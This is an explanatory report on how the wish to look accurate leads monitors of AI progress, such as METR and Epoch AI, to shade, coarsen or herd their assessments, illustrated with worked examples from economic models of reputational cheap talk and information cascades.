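# How Reputation Distorts Expert Warnings about AI Progress

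## Who monitors AI progress and how their reports are judged

Monitors of AI progress are people and organisations that publish assessments of how fast AI systems are improving. Governments, investors and the public rely on these assessments because they can seldom check the evidence themselves. A handful of companies hold much of it, and the rest takes expertise to interpret. By late 2026, a central question for monitors was whether AI progress had accelerated beyond its earlier trend, in particular because AI systems were doing part of the research.

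The evidence on whether AI research is accelerating is suggestive but ambiguous. A monitor that announces an acceleration will be remembered for a false alarm if the trend falls back, and one that calls the data inconclusive will be remembered for playing them down if research really has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in November 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the AI company Anthropic's pace at about twice its earlier rate, on evidence that often had "multiple plausible interpretations".

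A monitor that wants to look accurate does not always have reason to report what it believes and how uncertain it is, though doing so would seem a simple solution for an honest monitor.

### The monitors

METR is probably the best known of them. Its signature measure, the time horizon, is the length of software task that an AI system completes about half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. METR also tests models before release and reviews the risk reports that AI companies write about themselves. In spring 2026 it added a Frontier Risk Report, prepared with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR writes in its account of its mission that the world needs "evidence-backed early warnings", and issuing such warnings carries the risk of being mistaken.

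The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score. It also builds benchmarks, including MirrorCode, a joint project with METR that tests whether AI agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code.

The British government's AI Security Institute also monitors AI progress, publishing a Frontier AI Trends Report and tests of particular abilities. In one test, it found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

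AI companies also assess themselves. Anthropic's risk reports include a section arguing for a view of how much danger its models pose by automating research and development. In its review of the February 2026 edition, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic had not shown it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence that appeared later. If monitors were scored only on whether they turned out right, the report would get full marks despite the problems METR found.

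Individual forecasters also publish under their own names, often with numerical predictions. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but that by August progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Seven months later Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that progress had been faster than she expected. In January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, she had guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In February a new model measured around 12 hours, and she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours by December. Cotra had by then taken a job at METR, so the categories overlap.

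### Signals, errors and reputation

Suppose everyone, including the monitor, initially thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress has accelerated this year. That shared starting belief is the prior. The monitor then sees a company's internal data, which look like acceleration 80% of the time when acceleration is real and 20% of the time when it is not. These data are the monitor's private signal, meaning information that it sees and its audience does not. METR had a private signal in its work at Anthropic, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

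If the data do look like acceleration, the monitor should raise the chance it assigns to a real acceleration from 20% to 50%. Out of 100 such years, 20 would contain a real acceleration, and the data would show it in 16 of them. The data would also look like acceleration in 16 of the 80 years without one, so only 16 of those 32 years would contain a real acceleration. At even odds, the monitor is as likely to raise a false alarm by warning when there was no acceleration as it is to miss an event by staying quiet when there was one.

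After it reports, the monitor's prospects depend on its reputation, by which economists mean the audience's belief about how good the monitor's information is. The audience cannot observe that quality directly, so it compares the report with the truth once the truth is known. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert whose reputation is determined this way and conclude that the expert typically does not want to reveal its signal truthfully.

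In the same example, the audience, unlike the monitor, does not know how reliable the data are. It thinks the monitor is equally likely to be a good one, whose data point the right way 80% of the time, or a poor one, whose data are no better than a coin toss. It also takes the monitor's report at face value. If the monitor's call proves right, the audience's belief that it is a good one rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), about 62%. If the call proves wrong, that belief drops to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), about 29%. The drop is bigger than the rise because the audience expected the monitor to be right more often than not, so an error changes its belief more. False alarms and missed events do equal damage here, though real audiences may well punish one more than the other.

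Real audiences also rarely judge the full report. In notes on its science communication, METR (2025) concedes that short summaries of its findings are necessarily inaccurate, but explains that it writes them because people with less context would otherwise write worse ones. Its November assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR added that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not surprise it, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) noted. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that range and reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before. If the true figure turns out to be 1.3, the version most people saw will be wrong, even though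 METR's full text allowed for that figure.

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a tech world that on some days seems preoccupied with the latest update to METR's time-horizon chart. Few research groups have this many people waiting to see whether their findings were right.

### Three motives that produce the same report

A monitor might slant a report because it wants to look accurate, because it wants a particular decision taken, or because it has money or access at stake. People who argue about whether AI evaluators are trustworthy tend not to distinguish between these motives.

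In another 2006 paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen observe that professional advisers often care about seeming well informed rather than about what others decide based on their advice. A monitor with only this motive would care a great deal about whether its report looked good two years later, but not about whether AI companies slowed down or sped up after reading it.

A monitor that wants a certain decision, by contrast, gains from a slanted report even if nobody ever checks it. High estimates of acceleration help someone who thinks AI development is too dangerous at its present pace, while low ones help a company that hopes to release its next model without new rules. METR says it wants to help the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes", and its staff presumably have opinions about which decisions would do that. They can hold those opinions without bending their estimates to serve them, but an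 outsider cannot easily tell whether they have.

Critics usually cite money as the motive. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, drew 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that such rules do not address the main problem, because billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for the evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement around BP and Shell. His evidence bears on whether the public has reason to trust the evaluators,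 but he does not point to an assessment that came out differently because of who paid.

It is unclear which way funding would bias reports on AI progress. METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026, partly to track recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI). A donor who pays for that work might see a report of acceleration as a better reason to keep funding it than a report of little change.

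Evaluators who depend on a company for access have a plainer reason to be cautious. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access to the company. Such access is valuable to an evaluator, and the company can presumably end it. Publication terms matter too. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report under older terms, which gave Anthropic the right to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

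A report that finds "no clear sign of acceleration" could be accurate, or it could reflect a monitor's fear of a false alarm, a company's wish to be left alone, or an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The wording alone doesn't show which, but seeing how reports change with circumstances may help. Policy aims and financial interests push reports in much the same direction whatever the audience believes, while the effect of wanting to look accurate depends on what the audience already expects and which other experts it can use for comparison.

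The rest of this report is mainly about evaluators' wish for a good track record. This wish gets less scrutiny than their other motives because it looks like a virtue. Evaluators write conflict-of-interest policies to deal with money, but it is hard to imagine one that forbids caring about one's track record.

### Why AI progress is hard to score

All of this assumes that the truth comes out and that people recognise it. People can see whether a weather forecast was right the next morning, but with AI this can take a very long time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) mentions a bet about self-driving cars that he and a friend made in 2010 and that came due in March 2026.

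An acceleration takes longer to confirm than most things because it requires a run of data from before and after the change of pace. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example of how a trend can mislead in the meantime. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so growth in the total would speed up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company changed its pace. Only later data could show whether Anthropic would keep growing that fast once it made up most of the total.

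The monitor's report can also affect how much anyone finds out. Journalists and auditors look for evidence after a loud warning, but nobody looks if the monitor stays silent, and a missed event may go unnoticed for years.

Even with all the data, experts could disagree about what happened because they do not share a definition of acceleration. To say that progress has doubled in speed, one needs a scale on which each step means the same amount of progress, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of heat. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. The time horizon, which is measured in hours, comes closest, but its steps are also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30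 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A burst of progress on a time-horizon chart may partly reflect which part of the scale the models were crossing.

Other measures of progress give different answers. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, separates growth in the amount of code a company writes from growth in the speed of its research. If a research team spends half its time on work other than coding, and that work gets no faster, instant coding would at most double the team's pace. (Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling.) *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares public extrapolations with what companies report from their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI finds internally and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew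 far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. A monitor who had announced rapid acceleration that summer could therefore be right according to the public extrapolations but wrong according to OpenAI's internal figure.

The companies also make scoring difficult. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Capabilities have also become harder to measure. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's test suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was getting harder even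 as capabilities rose.

Finally, the audience has very few past events on which to score a monitor. In the worked example, one correct call raised the audience's confidence that the monitor was a good one from 50% to 62%. Passing 95% would take seven correct calls in a row, and since even the good monitor errs one time in five, about fifteen calls is more realistic. An office that issues storm warnings might make that many in a season, but a monitor of AI acceleration may make only one or two in a career. With so short a record, the audience is likely to judge the monitor instead by how sensible the report seemed when it came out and whether other experts agreed.

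This could lead a monitor whose data raised its estimate from 20% to 50% to publish a different number. It might publish 30% to stay close to what everyone already thinks, settle on the number other monitors have published, or publish 80% in the hope of being the one that predicted the outcome. When does the wish to look accurate lead a monitor to understate its findings, conform with other experts, or exaggerate?

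## Why experts lean toward the expected answer

Experts who want to look well informed tend to lean toward what their audience already believes, because a surprising report often looks like the product of bad evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of reputational cheap talk shows how this happens. "Cheap talk" means that the expert can make any report without effort or expense, including one that differs from the expert's private signal. Once the truth is known, the audience updates its belief about the expert's ability using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The expert cares only about that final belief.

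In this model, an expert's ability is how closely their signals track the truth. Experts don't know their own ability and start with the same beliefs about it as the audience. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that advisers hold information back when they want a different decision than the person they advise does. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, experts hold information back even without that conflict.

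### A monitor with two possible answers

Suppose AI progress either has accelerated this year or has not, and a monitor's data look either alarming or calm. The monitor's ability, t, ranges from 0 to 1, and its data point the right way with probability (1 + t)/2. The data are no better than a coin toss at t = 0 and always right at t = 1. The audience doesn't know t, so what matters is Et, the ability it expects on average. A monitor whose data are right 80% of the time on average has Et = 0.6.

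Suppose the audience thinks the monitor is equally likely to be excellent, with data that are right 95% of the time, or mediocre, with data right 65% of the time. If the audience takes reports at face value, a correct report raises the chance that the monitor is excellent from 50% to about 59%, and a wrong one lowers it to 12.5%. These figures are the same whether the monitor announced an acceleration or denied one. The monitor therefore does best to give whichever answer is more likely to be true, given its data and the prior.

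Honest reporting works only if alarming data put the probability of an acceleration above 50% and calm data put it below 50%. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, this requires a prior probability between (1 − Et)/2 and (1 + Et)/2, which for this monitor means between 20% and 80%. The table shows the monitor's prospects after it receives alarming data. "Expected reputation" is the probability the audience will eventually assign to the monitor being excellent, averaged over the two possible outcomes, acceleration and no acceleration.

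| Prior chance of acceleration | Chance after alarming data | Expected reputation if it warns | Expected reputation if it reports no acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 21% | 51% |
| 20% | 50% | 36% | 36% |
| 30% | 63% | 42% | 30% |

With a 5% prior, an acceleration would occur in 50 of every 1,000 years. The data would look alarming in 40 of those years and in 190 of the other 950. An alarm would therefore be wrong about five times in six, so the monitor more than doubles its expected reputation by reporting that nothing has happened. With a 30% prior, the same data make an acceleration more likely than not, so the monitor warns.

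In the 5% case, calm data would lower the chance of acceleration to about 1%, while alarming data would raise it to 17%. If a monitor keeps quiet about alarming data, its audience can't tell which of these risks it faces. Many people would take precautions at 17% that they would skip at 1%.

Publishing a probability such as "17%" instead of a yes or a no does not remove the monitor's incentive to give the expected answer, as long as the audience judges the evidence behind the number. Only a monitor with alarming data would honestly publish 17%. If no acceleration follows, the audience concludes that the data was misleading, and the monitor's reputation drops to 12.5%, the same as after an unqualified alarm. A monitor with alarming data would therefore do better to publish 1%.

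An audience that understands all this stops taking the reports at face value. Economists look for an equilibrium, where the expert reports in the way that serves it best given how the audience interprets reports, and the audience interprets them correctly. If the prior is outside the 20–80% range, the only equilibrium is one where the monitor's reports carry no information. Inside the range, honesty is possible but not assured. With the 30% prior, there is an equilibrium where the monitor reports honestly, another where its reports carry no information and everyone ignores them, and a third where a monitor with alarming data warns only four times in five.

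Experts lean toward whatever their audience expects, even if that is alarming. If everyone became more than 80% sure that AI research was accelerating, a monitor whose data showed no acceleration would withhold that finding. A more accurate monitor can honestly report more surprising findings, but to warn an audience that sees only a 5% chance of acceleration, its data would have to be right 95% of the time.

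The limits depend heavily on how the signals work. In the example, all alarming data are equally alarming. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) more realistically lets signal strength vary from worthless to strong. For an expert with Et = 0.5, the simple version allows honest reporting at any prior from 25% to 75%. When strength varies, the expert can convey something only if the prior is between about 49.3% and 50.7%. No expert, however reputable, can convey anything if the prior is below one third or above two thirds. Experts with weak evidence against the prior go along with it, so the audience assumes that anyone who dissents had strong evidence. It then judges dissenters more harshly if they are wrong, which deters more experts from dissenting. The 20% and 80% limits are therefore illustrative and rather optimistic.

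### Shading a number

Monitors often publish figures on a scale, such as how many times faster research is going than before. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, work out what happens to a forecast of this kind. Everyone starts out believing that the true figure is somewhere around μ, the prior mean. The forecaster's signal, s, equals the truth plus a random error. Both the prior uncertainty and the error follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the precision of each is one divided by its variance, so a more precise source has a narrower spread. Write ν for the precision of the prior and τ for the precision of the signal. The forecaster's honest estimate is a weighted average of the two:

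h(s) = [τ/(τ + ν)] × s + [ν/(τ + ν)] × μ

Suppose people expect AI research to be running at 1.2 times its old speed, the monitor's data indicate 2.0 times, and that expectation is as precise as the data. An honest monitor would then report the midpoint, 1.6. An audience that believes the monitor is honest can work backwards from 1.6 to infer that the data indicated 2.0.

The audience then judges the monitor by how close that signal comes to the truth, since better experts have smaller errors. But the monitor's own best estimate of the truth is 1.6, so it thinks its signal of 2.0 was probably 0.4 too high. It would look more skilled if the audience thought its signal had been 1.6. An honest monitor with a signal of 1.6 would report 1.4, so this one reports 1.4 too.

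In general the tempting report is h(h(s)), the honest formula applied twice:

h(h(s)) = [τ/(τ + ν)]² × s + (1 − [τ/(τ + ν)]²) × μ

Economists call this shading, which means reporting a value closer to the prior than one's own estimate is. The monitor has no reason to report less than 1.4. If it reported 1.3, the audience would infer a signal of 1.4, which is further from the true value the monitor expects.

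How much an expert shades depends on how good its evidence is. If the monitor's data were three times as precise as the prior, the honest report would be 1.8 and the shaded one 1.65, so three quarters of the news would still reach the audience. If the data were only a third as precise as the prior, the honest report would be 1.4 and the shaded one 1.25, which an audience that expected 1.2 would hardly notice. Early evidence of an acceleration is likely to be of this weaker kind. An expert with perfect evidence, or with no prior, would not shade its report.

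However, a forecast close to the prior is not necessarily shaded. The honest report of 1.6 was already well below the signal of 2.0, because a sensible forecaster gives the prior some weight. If the true figure were 2.0, the monitor would seem timid even though it had reported exactly what it believed. Ottaviani and Sørensen complain that the popular press often takes this pattern as a sign of herding.

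The monitor is tempted to shade its forecast because the audience uses the forecast to infer the signal behind it. If the audience had committed beforehand to scoring the monitor on the gap between its published number and the truth, its best report would have been 1.6.

### Why the reports become vague

A common summary of this research, that reputation makes experts' forecasts too cautious, is right only while the audience takes the forecasts at face value. If the audience knows that the monitor shades its forecasts, it hears 1.4, applies the formula in reverse, and concludes that the signal was 2.0. The monitor still wants the audience to think the signal was 1.6, so it must report 1.3. If the audience catches on to that too, the monitor moves to 1.25, and so on toward 1.2, where its report carries no information about the signal. No way of reporting is stable if the audience can always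 work out the exact signal.

The monitor can still send a coarse report, meaning one that merges many different signals into a few messages. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that there is always an equilibrium with two messages: the monitor reveals only whether its signal was above or below the prior mean. A sensible audience translates these messages into its best estimates of the truth:

low message = μ − √(2τ/[πν(ν + τ)]), high message = μ + √(2τ/[πν(ν + τ)])

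Suppose the prior for the speed-up has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the two precisions are still equal. The audience then estimates a speed-up of about 1.43 after hearing the high message, "faster than expected", and about 0.97 after hearing the low message.

These estimates are right on average. The monitor with a signal of 2.0 would honestly have reported 1.6, so its audience gets too low a figure. A monitor with a signal of 1.3 would honestly have reported 1.25, but it sends the same high message, so its audience gets too high a figure. These errors cancel out over all the signals that produce the high message, so an outsider who checked years of such reports would find no bias.

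The audience has still lost information. In this example, an honest number would cut the variance of its beliefs about the speed-up by 50%, while the two-message report cuts it by about 32%. Shading is in one way a milder problem than sending only one of two messages, because a reader who knew that the report of 1.4 was shaded could double its distance from 1.2 to recover the honest figure of 1.6. A reader told only "faster than expected" couldn't recover that figure.

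The vagueness doesn't help the monitor either. However it reports, a rational audience's belief about its ability will on average end up where it started, so a monitor that values its reputation in proportion to that belief gains nothing overall. Vague reports also hurt future audiences by making it harder to tell which monitors are good.

*Professional advice* shows that, with the signals it assumes, no equilibrium has more than two informative messages, so an expert can communicate the direction of the evidence but not its strength. When the prior is concentrated enough on one outcome other than the neutral midpoint, the expert can't communicate even the direction. Ottaviani and Sørensen acknowledge that these results depend heavily on their assumptions. They construct another kind of signal that supports three messages, and in the forecasting model the two-message equilibrium exists however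 strong the prior is. Readers can therefore rely on the theory's conclusion that some detail is lost, but not on the exact number of messages.

Their general theorem reaches the same conclusion without assuming bell curves. It covers signals that vary continuously and that reveal something about the expert's ability once the truth is known. For such signals, full honesty is "generically" impossible. Roughly, this means that honesty fails for almost any prior and almost any way of valuing reputation, and where it does work, a tiny change in either can break it. Honesty was possible in the two-state example because a monitor there could only choose between two quite different reports and couldn't adjust its report slightly.

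Ottaviani and Sørensen give two exceptions. One is an expert whose signal is either exactly right or pure noise, though the expert can't tell which. They may as well report the figure they saw, because any other has essentially no chance of being exactly right. The other is a question on which every answer seems equally likely beforehand, so the expert has nothing to lean toward. The speed of AI research fits neither exception, because everyone has some opinion about it and the evidence is nearly always partly right. A narrower question, such as whether a particular model completed a particular task, comes closer to the first.

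Some of a monitor's evidence may also have nothing to do with its skill. Suppose it reports a company's official headcount along with its own judgement of how much the staff's productivity has risen. The headcount would be equally reliable coming from anyone. The model then has an equilibrium in which the monitor reports such facts truthfully but conveys nothing of its own judgement, which is mainly what the audience needs from it.

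### When the audience ignores or misreads the report

Even an informative report may not change what the audience does. Vong (2025), in *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information*, studies an audience that wants to match its action to the truth and can rely either on an expert who wants to appear informed or on what it already knows. For example, a regulator might have to treat the year as either one of acceleration or a normal one. A report that raises its estimated probability of acceleration from 30% to 45% is informative, but the regulator would still treat the year as normal.

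Vong finds that the audience relies only on its prior information, however well informed the expert is, if and only if the quality of that information falls in a middle range. An audience that knows very little therefore listens to the expert. More surprisingly, so does one with very good information of its own, because in Vong's model precise prior information helps make the expert's reports useful again. A March 2026 revision keeps this result and also examines how the expert's initial reputation affects it.

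Vong's result concerns equilibria in which the expert's reports carry some information, so it doesn't contradict the two-state example, in which a confident prior silenced the monitor. If the result holds for AI, middling public knowledge is worst for monitors. Benchmark charts and company revenues give some evidence about whether AI progress has sped up, but they don't settle the question, so the public may now be in that middle range. It is hard to say how wide the range is in practice.

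*Reputational Cheap Talk with Misunderstanding* (Guembel and Rossetto, 2009) shows that the risk of being misunderstood can also keep an expert from speaking. In the paper's model, the expert knows how likely a particular message is to be misunderstood, but the audience doesn't. When the message people thought they heard turns out to be wrong, they can't tell whether the expert was wrong or they misheard. They therefore blame the expert less, but only by enough to account for an average amount of misunderstanding. An expert with an unusually confusing message would be blamed too much and does better to stay silent, which in the model leaves the expert's reputation unchanged.

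Suppose three experts each have a report, and readers would understand the reports correctly 95%, 80% and 65% of the time. Readers who expect all three to appear allow for the average, 80%. The expert with the 65% report would be blamed for some of the readers' mistakes, and so withholds it. The average for the remaining two is 87.5%, so the expert with the 80% report has the same problem and withholds that one too, leaving only the clearest report. Guembel and Rossetto suggest that if questions varied in difficulty, experts would similarly avoid any that they privately knew were hard to answer.

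Speaking to everyone at once makes the problem worse. In private, an expert could explain a complicated finding to people likely to understand it, but a public report can include only what is safe to say to every part of the audience. Guembel and Rossetto's real-world example is Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule of October 2000 that stopped companies from giving important information only to selected investors and analysts. In two industry surveys, 57% and 72% of respondents felt that companies disclosed less substantive information afterwards. Analysts who had just lost privileged access had reason to complain, so the surveys are weak evidence by themselves. Guembel and Rossetto also cite a study of conference calls, which found that companies that had held closed calls before the rule became more reluctant to hold calls after it.

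AI monitors face this problem whenever a news outlet drops the error range from their estimate, as Scripps News did with METR's. Under the model, METR would simplify its message or say nothing. But saying nothing is harder for METR than for the expert in the model, because people would notice if an organisation that exists to report on AI progress went quiet. Guembel and Rossetto accept that experts will speak more often if they are paid to or if silence reflects badly on them.

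### How well the model fits AI monitors

The audience in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model wants only to know how able the expert is, and it understands the expert's incentives perfectly. The people who follow AI monitors are more mixed. Other forecasters read the full reports and probably correct for some of the writers' habits, but most people see only a headline figure and take it at face value. A figure shaded toward the expected answer would mislead them, even if it didn't mislead more sophisticated readers. Some readers also have a favourite answer and will think better of a monitor that agrees with them, whether or not it turns out to be right.

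In theory, a clever enough judge could remove the pull toward the prior altogether. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a judge who has to pick out the true expert from two speakers, one of whom is a quack. The quack wants to give whatever answer is most likely to pass for an expert's. In one equilibrium, the judge's way of choosing between them makes every answer equally safe for the quack, and the expert reports the truth. However, this expert knows the exact state of the world and knows that it is the expert, and no AI monitor has that certainty.

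The model also requires the truth to come out eventually. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *Supplementary Material on Reputational Cheap Talk*, examine what happens if it never does, using the same kind of signal as in *Professional advice*. Unless the prior is evenly balanced, experts' reports then convey no information. With no facts to check reports against, some messages would sound more expert than others, and all experts would send those regardless of their evidence. The audience would then learn to ignore them. AI progress is a milder case because some evidence does eventually arrive, but the check on monitors weakens the longer that evidence takes and the more people dispute it.

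Experts may also face more scrutiny when they warn loudly than when they stay silent. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an adviser in a similar position, who can recommend a safe course or a risky one. People learn whether the adviser was right only if they follow the risky advice. If they take the safe course, the adviser's reputation doesn't change.

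The effect is large in the two-state example. Suppose people check warnings but never check reports of no acceleration, so a monitor that reports no acceleration keeps its 50% reputation. A correct warning would raise that to about 59%, and a false one would lower it to 12.5%. The monitor therefore gains from warning only if it is more than 80% sure of being right. With a 30% prior, alarming data makes it only 63% sure, so it doesn't warn, although it would if people checked both kinds of report.

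A good reputation can further increase how sure a monitor must be before warning. If the audience were initially 80% sure that the monitor was excellent, the monitor would have to be 89% sure before warning, because a success would add little to its reputation and a failure would take away a lot. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove a general version of this result, which they call "playing it safe at the top". It holds if failures become more damaging, relative to the benefit of successes, as an expert's reputation improves. For AI, it would mean that the best-known monitors are the slowest to warn. The condition may not always hold, and Lukyanov and Vlasova give examples in which the pattern reverses.

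A warning can also prevent people from finding out whether it was right. If an AI company slowed its research after a monitor reported an acceleration, nobody would learn how fast the research would otherwise have gone. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the expert's report doesn't affect the truth or what the audience can see of it. That is reasonable for a forecast of economic growth, but less so for a report read by the companies it describes.

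Evaluators that want governments and companies to make good decisions can still be tempted to shade their reports to improve their reputations. The *Supplementary Material* shows this with an expert that cares about both. An honest report makes the decision-maker's expected error as small as it can be, so shifting the report very slightly does almost no harm to the decision but brings a definite gain in reputation. An expert whose audience believes it to be honest will therefore shade at least a little, even if it cares mostly about the decision. How much it shades depends on the balance between the two aims, and an expert that cared only about good decisions would be fully honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the extreme vagueness of two-message reports returns only when the expert puts enough weight on reputation.

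Finally, the model assumes that experts know no more about their own skill than the audience does. Monitors surely know more than outsiders about some things, such as which of their tests have too few hard tasks. They probably know much less about how good they are at recognising an acceleration, because they have had so few chances to be right or wrong about one, so the assumption seems fair on that question. A monitor that was confident of its own skill would have a reason to depart further from the prior, since better experts tend to hold more extreme views, and could be tempted to exaggerate instead.

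## Why experts follow one another

An audience's expectations depend partly on what other experts have already told it. A monitor that publishes second therefore faces different expectations than the first monitor did, and readers will compare the two reports. The second monitor may agree with the first even if its own data suggest otherwise, either because agreeing makes it look good or because it thinks the first monitor has information it lacks. Economists call both kinds of behaviour herding.

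### Sharing the blame

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) presents the classic model of herding for reputation's sake, in which two company managers decide, one after the other, whether to make the same kind of investment. Each is either smart, with useful signals about whether the investment will pay off, or dumb, with signals that are pure noise. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is which. The managers care only about being thought smart, and under some conditions the second copies the first and ignores substantial private information.

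Scharfstein and Stein assume that smart managers receive similar signals. In lecture slides on the model, Moreno de Barreda (2011) describes smart managers as seeing "a piece of the same truth", while each dumb manager sees unrelated noise. Good evidence is sometimes wrong, and then it misleads all the smart managers together. Agreement between two managers is therefore a sign of skill even when both turn out to be wrong.

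The table covers two monitors like the one in the first worked example, each equally likely to be good (right 80% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time), with a prior of 50%. It shows how likely the audience thinks it is that the second monitor is good once the truth is known, if the audience takes both reports at face value. In the middle column, two good monitors always see the same thing. In the last column, the monitors' errors are independent.

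| Second monitor's result | Good monitors see the same thing | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right, like the first | 65% | 62% |
| Right alone | 53% | 62% |
| Wrong, like the first | 46% | 29% |
| Wrong alone | 13% | 29% |

If good monitors see the same thing, the second monitor's reputation falls from 50% to 46% when both monitors are wrong, but to 13% when it alone is wrong. When its data contradict the first monitor's report, the two signals cancel out, so either answer is equally likely to be right. But its expected reputation is about 56% if it agrees with the first monitor and 33% if it dissents.

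If the audience understands this, it knows the second monitor would have agreed regardless of its data. The audience therefore learns nothing from the report and leaves the monitor's reputation at 50%. That is still better than the 33% the monitor would have after dissenting, so it keeps copying.

### Following others because they may be right

People who don't care about their reputations can also end up copying each other. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of this in 1992, and the result became known as an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their private information.

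In their example, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right more often than not, and can see what earlier people chose but not why. Ann follows her signal and adopts. Bob adopts too if his signal is favourable. If it is unfavourable, it cancels out Ann's and he tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol knows that Ann's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was, so she adopts even if her own is unfavourable. Because Carol would have adopted whatever her signal was, Dan learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, and he adopts as well. Any number of people can then adopt because of the first two choices, the second of which may have been decided by a coin toss.

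If people could see each other's signals, evidence would keep accumulating and they would eventually settle on the right choice. When they see only each other's choices, evidence stops accumulating once a cascade starts. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research on patients who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. These patients were presumably not trying to impress anyone with their judgment.

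### Three monitors in a row

Reputational herding doesn't generally require correlated signals, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show in a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, which had concluded that it did. The original model makes an assumption that, in its symmetric version, holds only if the prior is exactly 50%. With that prior and independent errors, a second expert whose signal contradicts the first report expects the same reputation whether they agree or disagree with it (45% in the example above). If the errors are correlated, agreeing becomes the better choice. With any other prior, the first report can shift the audience's expectations enough to make the second expert herd even without correlation.

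For example, suppose three monitors report in turn on whether AI progress has accelerated, and each can say only that it has or that it hasn't. Each monitor's data are right 80% of the time on average, with independent errors, and the public thinks there is a 30% chance that progress has accelerated.

The first monitor sees calm data and honestly reports no acceleration, so the public probability of acceleration falls to about 10%. The second monitor sees alarming data, which brings its own estimate back up to 30%. But a monitor of this quality benefits from warning honestly only if the public probability is at least 20% before it reports, so it also reports no acceleration. It would have reported the same with calm data, so the public learns nothing and stays at 10%. The third monitor also sees alarming data and reports no acceleration for the same reason.

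Anyone who could see all three signals would put the chance of acceleration at about 63%, but the public puts it at 10% after reading three reports that deny an acceleration.

The outcome depends on the order of the reports. If the two monitors with alarming data had gone first, both would have warned and the public probability would have risen to 87%. The third monitor would then have ignored its calm data and joined them. If the monitor with calm data had gone second, all three would have reported honestly and the public probability would have ended at 63%. The same evidence can therefore lead to a public probability of 10%, 63% or 87%.

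Adding monitors to the end of the line does not fix this. In about 24% of years with a real acceleration, a very long line would end up agreeing that nothing had happened, while a single monitor reporting honestly would miss only 20%. The long line would raise false alarms in about 5% of normal years, compared with 20% for the single monitor, but properly pooling a hundred independent sets of data would almost never give a wrong result in either direction.

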